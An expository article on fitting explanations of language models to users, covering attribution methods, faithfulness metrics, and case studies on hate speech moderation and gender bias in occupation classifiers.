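# Fitting explanations of language models to particular tasks and users

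## Kinds of explanation and the tests they must pass

A language model is a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text. It computes its results using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given text led to a given result. An explanation is any output meant to show why a model produced a given result, such as highlighted words, a written reason, a cited source, or a feature found inside the network. Researchers have built many methods for producing explanations, often without deciding who would read them. But an explanation that suits one user can be useless to another, because their jobs differ. A content moderator has little time to decide on a single post, a hospital coder has to justify a diagnosis code from the text of a record, and an auditor wants to know how a model treats thousands of patients.

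In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that a system needs no explanation if its errors do little harm or long use has shown that it works, and they give postal code sorting as an example. They argue that explanations are needed when the people who set up the problem could not write down everything they cared about. For example, a loan model might satisfy every fairness rule its developers encoded and still discriminate in a way they had not thought of, which an explanation could help someone notice.

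Two kinds of model recur in this literature. A text classifier reads a whole text and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. Developers have usually built classifiers on encoder models such as BERT, which process a text in both directions at once (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Transparent AI*). A generative language model, such as GPT-4 and its successors, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from those before it. Explaining a classifier's output means explaining one number, while a generated answer of two hundred tokens contains two hundred predictions. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) notes that many explanation methods handle such answers badly because they were designed to explain a single decision.

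### One sentence, explained several ways

Take the review "The soup was not good", and suppose that a classifier gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.90. Without the word "good" the probability is 0.60, without "not" it is 0.10, and without either word it is 0.50. (All figures for this sentence are illustrative.)

Feature attribution gives each input word a score for how much it contributed to the output. The cheapest version uses attention, the mechanism by which the network mixes information between words. Each word already carries an attention weight, so one can simply display the weights, though researchers have disputed since 2019 whether they explain anything. Another version, input times gradient, starts from the list of numbers $x_i$ by which the network represents word $i$. The gradient is the rate at which the output $m$ would change if those numbers shifted slightly, and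 the score is

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}.$$

This estimates what the word adds, but it extrapolates from a tiny shift, and taking "not" out of a sentence is a large one.

LIME works without access to the network's internals. It deletes words at random, records the classifier's output for each variant, and fits a surrogate, which is a simple, readable model that imitates the complex one for sentences close to the original. With the four variants above weighted equally, the best-fitting linear surrogate starts at 0.325, adds 0.45 for "not" and subtracts 0.05 for "good". (LIME normally gives more weight to variants close to the original.) The surrogate therefore gives 0.725 for the full sentence, while the classifier gave 0.90. Palikhe and colleagues list among LIME's weaknesses that the contributions need not add up to the output.

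SHAP repairs that with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. One adds the words in every possible order and averages what each contributes on arrival. For "not" there are two orders:

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.60-0.50)+(0.90-0.10)\right] = 0.45$$

The same sum for "good" gives −0.05. The two scores add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.50 and 0.90. The number of variants doubles with every extra word, so an exact answer for twenty words takes about a million runs of the classifier, and practical versions have to approximate. There is also no agreed way to "remove" a word, and different choices give different scores.

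"Good" scores only −0.05, although the complaint needs the word, since "The soup was not" is hardly a complaint. "Good" pushes one way alone and the other way after "not", so its average score is close to zero. A list of word scores relies on what *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls the linearity assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. Negation breaks this assumption because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it.

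A rationale is a span of the input offered as the evidence for a prediction, in this example "not good". Either a person or a model can mark it. In one common design, a first network selects the span and a second network predicts the label from that span alone. We then know which words the second network used, but still not why the first network chose them.

A free-text explanation is a reason that a language model writes in ordinary sentences, such as "The reviewer denies that the soup was good, which is a complaint." It reads better than the kinds of explanation above and takes only a prompt to produce. Calderon and Reichart distinguish two groups of systems. The first writes the reason and then predicts the label from that reason alone. The second produces the two together, or the label first. In the second group, nothing in the design forces the written reason to match the computation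 that led to the label.

The remaining two kinds of explanation examine the model's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to detect one property. To build a probe for negation, a researcher leaves the language model unchanged, collects its activations for many sentences with and without a negation, and trains the small classifier to tell them apart. If the probe detects negation in the soup review, the network contains that information, but the probe gives no evidence about whether the network used it for the label.

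With a probe, the researcher decides in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a way of finding features without such a list. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a long list of features $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make the following sum small:

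$$L = \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the second relative to the first. For the soup review, perhaps three features out of sixteen thousand would be active, and someone who read other texts that activate them might name them "negation", "food" and "disappointment". Those names are guesses from examples, and the training objective has no term that rewards readable features. Simpler methods have also outperformed sparse autoencoders in several direct comparisons.

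### Faithful, plausible, useful

Three properties of an explanation matter, and it can have any of them without the others. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how closely it agrees with the evidence a person would give. Usefulness is how much it improves the user's speed, accuracy or judgement. One of the main harms an explanation can cause is increased over-reliance, where people accept a model's output when it is wrong.

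Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least put the judge on guard. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need one. Annotators' ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility, even if the questionnaire uses another term.

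Better performance by users doesn't establish faithfulness either. They argue this with a thought experiment about a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. The example is extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect.

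Researchers have mostly tested faithfulness using assumptions about what it implies. One is that if two models always give the same outputs, a faithful method should explain them in the same way. This presumes that the models also reason in the same way, which two differently trained networks may not. Another assumption is that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations. A third is that if certain words mattered, deleting them should change the output.

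DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned the deletion test into two measures in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Write $m(x)$ for the probability that the model gives its chosen label on input $x$, and $r$ for the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input with the rationale removed. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the rationale goes, and a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale stays, and here, despite the name, a low value is good. Either can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model grew more confident without its supposed evidence.

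For the soup review, with 0.90 for the full sentence:

| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "not" | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| "soup" | 0.91 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.40 |

"Soup" scores poorly on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but the two measures rank "not" and "not good" differently. Removing "not" leaves a compliment, so the probability falls sharply and comprehensiveness is high, although "not" alone gives the classifier very little information. Most people would choose "not good", which does better on sufficiency and worse on comprehensiveness. Removing words can also make the input ungrammatical. Without "soup", it reads "The was not good", and a change in the output may be due as much to the odd wording as to the missing word.

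When a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results. They measure plausibility separately, by overlap with the human rationale. If a person marks "not good" and the model marks "was not good", they share two of the three marked words, an overlap of 0.67, and the benchmark counts anything above 0.5 as a match. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators on rationales ranged from 0.62 on a dataset of yes/no questions to 0.85 on a dataset of fact-checking claims (1 would be perfect), so whether an explanation counts as plausible depends partly on whose rationale is the standard.

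Their results show that the more plausible explanation can be the less faithful one. On movie reviews, attention weights ranked words more like people did than LIME scores (0.417 against 0.280, with random scores at 0.259), but LIME did better on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). On the fact-checking claims, attention reached a comprehensiveness of 0.037, barely above the 0.034 of random scores, while LIME reached 0.212. These numbers come from BERT-generation classifiers and are dated, but the measures are still in use.

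Strict faithfulness may be out of reach. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did, and a determined critic can always find such an input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging how faithful a method is by degree, for a particular task and model or for a particular region of inputs. This suits methods built for one job, since their designers need only show that the explanation holds for that job.

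### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim order the possible tests by how close they come to real use.

The cheapest tests, called functionally grounded evaluation, involve no people. A researcher computes a formal proxy for an explanation's quality, such as comprehensiveness or the number of words highlighted. This kind of evaluation suits immature methods and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical, but it assumes someone has already shown that the proxy matters to people.

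Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. Lay participants cost less than doctors and are easier to find. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. To test whether an explanation lets them predict the model's output, they might see the review with "not good" highlighted and say which label the model gave, whether or not that label was correct. They can also be asked what change to the review would turn the label to "positive".

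Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users as they do their own work. For example, if a method is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to make diagnoses and the experimenter counts their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim say an important baseline is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. These studies are slow and expensive, but they are the only ones that directly test what the designers set out to achieve.

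Their rule is that the claim should match the test. A better comprehensiveness score means that deleting the words an explanation picks out lowers the model's confidence in its prediction more. Whether the explanation helps a moderator make fewer mistakes must be tested separately.

### What can be fitted to a task

The first step is to decide what to explain, which may be a label, the order of two search results, or one sentence in a long answer. The mathematics depends on this choice; for a ranking, the explanation must account for the difference between two documents' scores.

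People who ask why usually have an alternative in mind, and the answer depends on it. Suppose the classifier also has a "neutral" label. The label is negative rather than positive because of "not", but it may be negative rather than neutral because of "good", the word that makes the sentence a judgement at all. An explanation that doesn't state the alternative may answer a question the user did not ask.

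Vocabulary matters as much. Scores on single words work for a five-word review, but most people can't take in several pages of them, so Calderon and Reichart recommend explaining in terms of concepts instead, such as the service or the food. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term "cognitive chunks" for the units in which a person organises information. A clinician can take in "neurological disorder" as one chunk, while a layperson would need the list of diseases. But a person or model must translate the words into concepts, and a translation error makes the explanation unfaithful even if the underlying scores were sound.

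The right length for an explanation depends on its reader. In *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) advise designers to decide, before choosing a method, whether the user needs an explanation of one case or of the whole model, how much time the user has, what the user already knows, and which part of the problem needs explaining. Statisticians consider regression weights interpretable, but the weights mean little to anyone else. Most people can read a decision tree if it is drawn as a tree.

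Calderon and Reichart surveyed which kinds of explanation different users choose. They searched for papers on interpreting models of language, kept about 2,000 from 2015 to 2024, and had a language model label each by field and method. One of them checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with more than 90 per cent of the labels. They count papers from natural language processing (NLP) as work by developers and papers from other fields as work by non-developers. Feature attribution was the most common method in both groups. Explanations of how internal components work were about five times as common among developers as among non-developers. In healthcare, 66.5 per cent of papers explained individual cases, which fits a field where the question concerns one patient. In neuroscience, 75 per cent explained the model as a whole.

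The largest shift came with generative models. Outside NLP, 48.7 per cent of papers from 2023 and 2024 that used a large language model relied on free-text explanations, compared with 6.2 per cent of those that did not. Inside NLP, the figures were 30.8 and 10.9 per cent. Free-text explanations, which have the weakest claim to faithfulness, thus became the most common kind among people poorly equipped to check them, which Calderon and Reichart call concerning.

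The counts show which methods researchers used. They don't measure what doctors or social scientists want, because nobody surveyed them. Calderon and Reichart suspect that many researchers outside NLP picked LIME or SHAP because the software was familiar and well documented. Only 2 per cent of papers used concept-level explanations, which Calderon and Reichart expect non-experts to find most helpful. That may be more because few such methods were available than because few people wanted them.

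### Judging explanations by the decisions they enable

If usage is a poor guide to need, one might look at what people do differently once they have an explanation. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose this as a standard for the whole field in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made, toward a goal outside interpretability. Actionability varies by degree in two ways, concreteness and validation. A specified change to a training set is concrete, while "could inform safety research" is vague. Validation depends on whether anyone has carried out the action and measured a benefit.

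By this standard they find much of the field wanting. Researchers can publish a new method without showing any use for it, often test on small models and artificial tasks, and compare their method with other interpretability methods when a simple prompt might have done the job. At a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer faulted 21.8 per cent of the submissions for not being actionable enough. Part of the remedy is to say who is supposed to act, and Orgad and colleagues separate five audiences:

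| Audience | What they might do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; ways to change behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Fix failures in one application | Explanations of errors |
| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the reasoning; improve their workflow | Explanations tied to features of the domain |
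| End users | Trust or override an output | A general reason in everyday terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules on compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

The most direct test of an explanation for practitioners and end users is whether it helps them decide better or faster, or rely on the model more sensibly. Orgad and colleagues concede that explanations have not reliably helped in earlier experiments.

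The proposal joined an existing debate. In late 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues, called for research tied to proxy tasks, which are concrete tests of whether a method makes progress toward a goal that matters. Bau (2025) replied with *In Defense of Curiosity*, which uses the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, as its main example. Around 1600 they were grinding lenses for spectacles, which had great practical value. Galileo used Murano glass to improve the telescope and had his salary doubled after showing the Venetian Senate distant ships. He then turned the telescope to the sky, with no such practical purpose. Bau argues that AI systems give people a second example of intelligence for the first time, and one they can take apart, and that questions such as what it means to think deserve study "even if there is no practical reason".

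The story is weaker evidence than it seems, because it selects a case where curiosity paid off. A commenter on the post also objected that Galileo's curiosity had a purpose, since he had long been wrestling with whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The pragmatists allow exploration as long as researchers check the result with a proxy task. In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said this check is needed because researchers fool themselves very easily.

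Some months later, Orgad and colleagues wrote that they do not disagree with Bau. They interpret him as saying that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful, and they reply that the field should track usefulness without demanding it of every project. This addresses only part of his argument, since Bau also values the answers for their own sake. The disagreement hardly arises when an explanation is made for a moderator or a hospital coder, who has a decision to make and can fairly ask that the explanation help with it.

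Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted commas pose a harder problem for the decision standard. Orgad and colleagues include faithfulness among their criteria, but they list it under actions that change a model's output. For explanations that people use at work, they list better task performance, understandability, and stability from one run to the next. Random highlights would fail on stability, but a program that always marked the same irrelevant words when the model was right, and the same commas when it was wrong, could pass all three. This would not harm a user who only needs to know when to distrust the model, but an auditor who reads the highlights as evidence of what the model relied on would approve a false explanation.

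## Flagging hate speech for content moderators

A content moderator decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules. On large platforms, software removes the posts it scores as near-certain violations, and trained people judge the rest, along with posts that users report and appeals against removals. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) timed professional moderators at Snapchat, who spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post.

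A moderator reviewing flagged posts already knows that each one may break the rules, so the label "hate speech" adds almost nothing. The moderator still has to find whom the post attacks, check whether the policy protects that group, work out what the post says about it, and decide whether the writer means it. One post in the Snapchat experiment reads "Women like me are scum? Shut up". It mentions a protected group and contains a dehumanising phrase, but the last two words reject the insult, so the post breaks no rule. An explanation fitted to this job would point to those parts of the post faster than the moderator could find them unaided.

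### Evidence marked by annotators

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built *HateXplain*, which they describe as the first benchmark hate speech dataset in which people had marked the evidence. It has 20,148 English posts from Twitter and from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and named the groups it targeted. If the majority called a post hateful or offensive, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label, about five and a half on average. Chance-corrected agreement on the labels was modest, at 0.46. Mathew and colleagues excluded from their analysis the 919 posts on which all three annotators chose different labels.

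They then trained two versions of each classifier, one on the labels alone and one on the labels and the highlights. Training for the second version also penalised the model when its attention weights differed from the annotators' highlights. The explanations in the table are the models' attention weights. The plausibility column measures how well these weights rank highlighted words above other words, with 1 as a perfect score. The recurrent network is an older design than BERT and reads a text word by word in each direction.

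| Model | Accuracy | Plausibility | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, trained with highlights | 0.629 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT | 0.690 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, trained with highlights | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |

The most accurate model had the least plausible explanations of the three, and the worst sufficiency. Training BERT on the highlights improved its accuracy by less than a point but made its attention weights resemble the highlights less. This may be partly because Mathew and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty for classification performance rather than for explanations. The results also depend on the explanation method. When LIME scores were used instead of attention, the same training raised comprehensiveness from 0.436 to 0.500.

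The highlights had a clearer benefit in reducing bias. One bias measure is the chance that a model ranks a toxic post mentioning a group above a harmless post mentioning the same group. Training BERT on the highlights raised this chance from 0.762 to 0.807, averaged over ten groups with extra weight on the groups the model handles worst.

HateXplain's labels are unreliable. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a newer model that disagreed with the dataset's label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with a background in hate speech detection reviewed those posts and judged 335 of them to be problematic cases, such as posts labelled "normal" that contained derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only the disagreements, so the figure doesn't measure how many labels are wrong overall. But with this many doubtful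 labels, a difference of a few points in accuracy on this dataset is weak evidence that one classifier is better than another.

### Classifiers that react to the names of groups

Developers can use attributions to find out what a classifier has learned, even if moderators don't see the attributions. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on Gab posts and found that it flagged a New York Times sentence saying that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black".

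To see why, they scored each word $w$ by masking it and recording how far the model's hate score $s$ fell. They repeated this with the neighbouring words replaced by alternatives that a language model proposed, and averaged the results:

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\right]$$

Averaging over many neighbourhoods isolates a word's own contribution. Slurs scored highly, as they should, but so did "jews", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim". "Nitrous" was also in the top twenty, presumably because BERT splits rare words into pieces and "nitrous" shares a piece with a slur.

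Kennedy and colleagues then added the scores to the training objective. If $\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary classification loss and $S$ is a list of 25 group names, the model minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} [\phi(w)]^2$$

Training now penalizes the model whenever a group name on its own raises or lowers the hate score, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn that a name next to certain other words makes a post hateful. Deleting the names from every post is a cruder fix because it also removes the information about whom a post attacks.

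They tested both fixes on held-out Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the group names. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations, so nearly every flag would be a false alarm. Recall is the share of hateful posts the model catches, and F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

| Training on Gab | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Accuracy on news articles (%) |
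|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group names deleted | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

With the stronger penalty, false alarms on news articles fell from about 22 per cent to 10. Deleting the names reduced them by the same amount, but the model trained with the penalty caught more of the hateful posts. The differences in F1 between BERT and the two penalised versions are within the spread of ten training runs. After training with the penalty, words such as "poisoned", "blamed" and "infection" moved up the list of important words.

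The result has replicated only in part. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the code and found a similar gain on Gab, with lower scores throughout. For a model trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, Kennedy and colleagues had reported that accuracy on the news articles rose from 92.3 to 95.4 per cent, but in the rerun it fell from 91.9 to 90.9. The penalty also applies only to the names on the list. The models still could not handle posts that require reasoning across sentences, such as one that reports a slur against several countries and then adds that the speaker was telling the truth.

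### Attributions built into the network

Kennedy and colleagues had to estimate what each word contributed, because an ordinary network offers no exact account. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, change the network so that it does. For any one input, a conventional network behaves almost like a weighted sum,

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x + b(x)$$

where $x$ is the numbers representing the words, $W(x)$ is a set of weights that depends on the input, and $b(x)$ is an offset. One could take each word's share of $W(x)\,x$ as its contribution. But the offset belongs to no word, and the weights respond to much that has nothing to do with the task.

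Wang and colleagues therefore remove every offset and replace the basic operation of each unit with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^{T}x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the unit's weight vector scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how well the input's direction matches it. With $B = 1.5$, a unit whose match is 0.9 keeps 95 per cent of its output, and one whose match is 0.3 keeps 55 per cent. With $B = 2.5$, they keep 85 and 16 per cent. To produce a strong output, a unit has to learn weights that closely match patterns useful for the task. The method starts from a pre-trained model such as BERT, makes these changes, and then trains the model on the classification task. For each input, the layers can be multiplied together into one set of weights, and the tokens' contributions add up exactly to the model's score.

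An exact sum doesn't predict what deleting a word will do, because the weights depend on the whole post and the deletion changes the contributions of all the other words. The soup problem from the previous section also remains. Wang and colleagues found that "not good" gets a sensible total, but "good" within it may score positive in one text and negative in another.

Deletion tests on HateXplain favour B-cos. Removing the words it scored highest lowered BERT's confidence by 0.60 on average, against 0.45 for the best conventional methods applied to an ordinary BERT. Keeping only those words, which tests sufficiency, made the model slightly more confident than the full post did. The two networks may differ in their sensitivity to deletions, but input times gradient reached only 0.45 on the same B-cos network, so the B-cos attributions themselves do seem to be better. The advantage is less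 consistent over Saloss, an earlier method that trains a conventional model to have more faithful attributions. Saloss reached 0.59 with BERT, and with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, it beat B-cos by 0.56 to 0.51, although B-cos still led on sufficiency.

Fast explanations are an advantage in a moderation queue. In a test on film reviews, a B-cos explanation took 0.08 seconds to compute, compared with 6.8 seconds for LIME and 37 for an approximation of Shapley values. However, B-cos lowered accuracy on HateXplain from 80.8 to 78.6 per cent on the simpler question of whether a post is toxic.

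A second drawback, more worrying for moderation, is that the B-cos models wrongly associated the word "black" with toxicity more strongly than conventional BERT did. Annotators had labelled 49 per cent of the test posts containing the word as toxic. Conventional BERT flagged 53 per cent of them, the B-cos model with $B = 1.5$ flagged 57 per cent, and the one with $B = 2.5$ flagged 74 per cent. Kennedy and colleagues tried to train out this same fault. One post criticised America as so racist that people think Asians are smarter than "blacks and hispanics". The $B = 1.5$ model was 93 per cent confident that the post was toxic, but only 9 per cent confident when "blacks" was changed to "whites". The explanation did highlight "blacks", so a moderator who saw it could recognise a bad reason for the flag, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether moderators would. Five annotators rated the explanations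 as clearer and closer to human reasoning than three alternatives, which is evidence of plausibility.

### A timed test with professional moderators

Calabrese and colleagues ran the application-grounded test that the work above lacks. They asked 25 Snapchat moderators, none of them new hires, to judge 2,400 posts each, 800 in each of three conditions. In one condition, moderators saw only the post. In another, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, which a classifier with a fixed list of labels could supply. In the third, they saw the post with tagged spans. For "immigrants are parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

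The posts and tags came from PLEAD, a public dataset in which people annotated these spans. In every condition, 80 per cent of the posts were hateful and had correct explanations, 10 per cent broke no rule although the system had supposedly flagged them, and 10 per cent were hateful but had wrong explanations. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and rotated the blocks of posts among them. They told the moderators to judge the post, not the explanation, and informed them that the platform was recording their times. The estimates below allow for the length of each post and each moderator's usual speed.

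| | Policy text | Tagged spans |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Moderators faster / unchanged / slower | 20% / 52% / 28% | 36% / 52% / 12% |
| Used it consistently / when in doubt / never | 8% / 80% / 12% | 60% / 32% / 8% |
| Preferred this condition | 8% | 84% |

The policy text had no detectable effect, which makes sense for people who know the policy by heart. The tags reduced the time moderators took by 7.4 per cent on average, or 18 minutes over 800 posts, which take about four hours. Most moderators showed no significant change. All three who slowed down with the tags had seen that condition first, and nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual ones, so some of them probably needed time to adjust. This adjustment is unlikely to have produced the saving, because the tags came first slightly more often than the other conditions.

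Accuracy did not change significantly in either condition, but this result could hide over-reliance because 90 per cent of the posts were violations. A moderator who agreed with every flag would have scored 90 per cent, while the most accurate moderator without explanations scored 92. Accepting the flag was still correct on hateful posts with wrong tags, so only the harmless posts with invented evidence could reveal over-reliance. Each moderator saw 80 of those per condition. Calabrese and colleagues checked them separately and found no significant change in accuracy, which is the study's best evidence that the tags did not mislead people. They measured accuracy against crowdsourced labels, though platforms treat the moderators' own decisions as the standard.

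The larger doubt is that people wrote the explanations, and the researchers edited the deliberate errors by hand to make them less obvious. The best published model for producing such tags had an F1 of about 53 per cent, and Calabrese and colleagues kept it out of the experiment because explanations that were wrong half the time would have hidden the effect of correct ones. That was a reasonable way to find out which format helps, but it means moderators saved the 1.34 seconds with tags far better than any model could then produce. Moderators noticed and criticised the errors even when 80 per cent of the explanations were correct. With many more errors, they might have spent the saved time checking the tags, or ignored them as they mostly ignored the policy text.

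Tags also don't make the hardest posts easier to judge. The moderators said that slang, unfamiliar words and symbols, and missing cultural context made them unsure in their regular job. Highlighting a word doesn't help someone who doesn't know what it means. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free-text explanations for these cases, which might improve accuracy but not speed.

### When the written reason is wrong

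An earlier experiment is a reason to be cautious about that suggestion. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, explain why each of 100 tweets from HateXplain was hateful and also why it was not. About 2,400 crowdworkers in the United States rated the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). One group rated them without any explanation, and the other groups read GPT-3's explanations first.

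The explanations moved the ratings toward the view they supported. Tweets labelled non-hateful averaged 3.16 without an explanation, 3.64 after a short argument that they were hateful, and 2.73 after a short argument that they were not. For hateful tweets, a short argument that they were harmless lowered the average from 3.96 to 3.57. A longer, step-by-step version of that argument had no significant effect, perhaps because GPT-3's defence of the tweets was strained and readers noticed.

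Wang, Hee and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20 per cent of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority of three raters who had read an explanation disagreed with the majority of three other raters who had not. But the original annotators had split on half of the tweets, so two groups of three would sometimes have disagreed without any explanation. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence of persuasion.

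Expertise probably affects how well people resist wrong explanations. Moderators apply a written policy that they know well, while the crowdworkers had a one-sentence definition and a five-point scale. Lay readers who check factual claims over-rely on written reasons too. But the two experiments can't establish that professionals resist wrong explanations and crowdworkers don't, because they differ in much more than who took part. GPT-3's text made a case for a verdict, while the tags pointed to words that a moderator could check at a glance. The crowdworkers might read a case for either verdict, whatever the tweet's label, while the moderators mostly saw correct explanations. The outcomes also differ, since a half-point shift on a rating scale may not change a yes-or-no decision. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to give professional moderators written reasons from a current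 model, some of them wrong, and give crowdworkers the tags.

Wang, Hee and colleagues recommend showing the case for and the case against side by side, which left the average ratings almost unchanged. The step-by-step version misled the fewest people, but it averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with it did not scroll to the end. Reading 173 words takes 43 seconds at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, more than twice as long as a Snapchat moderator spends on the whole decision.

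## Sorting biographies by occupation: explanations that hide or reveal bias

Unlike a content moderator, who judges one post at a time, a fairness reviewer has to judge a whole model. Recruiters often look through people's websites to find out their occupations, and a classifier can do this for them. The reviewer has to check whether the classifier works equally well for men and women. A natural first step is to look at the words it relied on, since few people would approve a model that classifies someone as a nurse because of the word "she".

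*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019) introduced the dataset used in much of the research on this task. It contains 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Each opens with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", which supplies the correct label, and the classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest. Most of the biographies are in the third person, so the pronouns reveal the subject's gender (the dataset covers only "he" and "she") and the classifier can use them as a shortcut. Only 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data were women, so a classifier that can't otherwise tell a surgeon from a physician does better by predicting "surgeon" when the pronoun is "he".

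To measure the harm, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how often the classifier recognises women and men who really have occupation $y$:

$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{woman},\, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{man},\, Y=y)$$

Here $Y$ is the true occupation and $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one. The simplest classifier, which looks only at which words occur, recognised 71 per cent of the male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 points. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would get a pool with 11.6 per cent women instead of 14.6. Across the 28 occupations, the gap correlated at 0.85 with the share of women in the occupation, so the classifier tended to recognise a smaller share of whichever gender was in the minority. If one classifier's results become the candidate pool for the next, the imbalance grows with each round.

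Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" narrowed the gaps and left accuracy about the same, but the correlation fell only to 0.74. The remaining text still carries information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to guess gender from these stripped biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The classifiers were right 65.5 to 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

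They then used attention weights to look for words that stood in for the pronouns. The candidates were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". A network trained without pronouns gave "women" more attention than one trained with them. The method assumes that attention weights "indicate which tokens are most predictive", an assumption that other researchers challenged a month later.

### The dispute over attention

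The network in question first passes the text through a recurrent layer, which produces a vector $h_i$ for each word. Attention gives each vector a weight $\alpha_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the network predicts the label from the weighted sum:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The recurrent layer has already mixed information between words, so the vector at "practises" may also record that "she" came just before it. This means $\alpha_i$ can't safely be read as word $i$'s share of the decision.

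*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention ranks words in the same order as other measures of importance. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, attention on film reviews scored 0.37 against gradients and about 0.30 against the effect of deleting each word. Agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words, which suggests that this mixing lowers agreement. Jain and Wallace caution that gradients are not a definitive measure of importance either, and that a long tail of irrelevant words may lower the scores.

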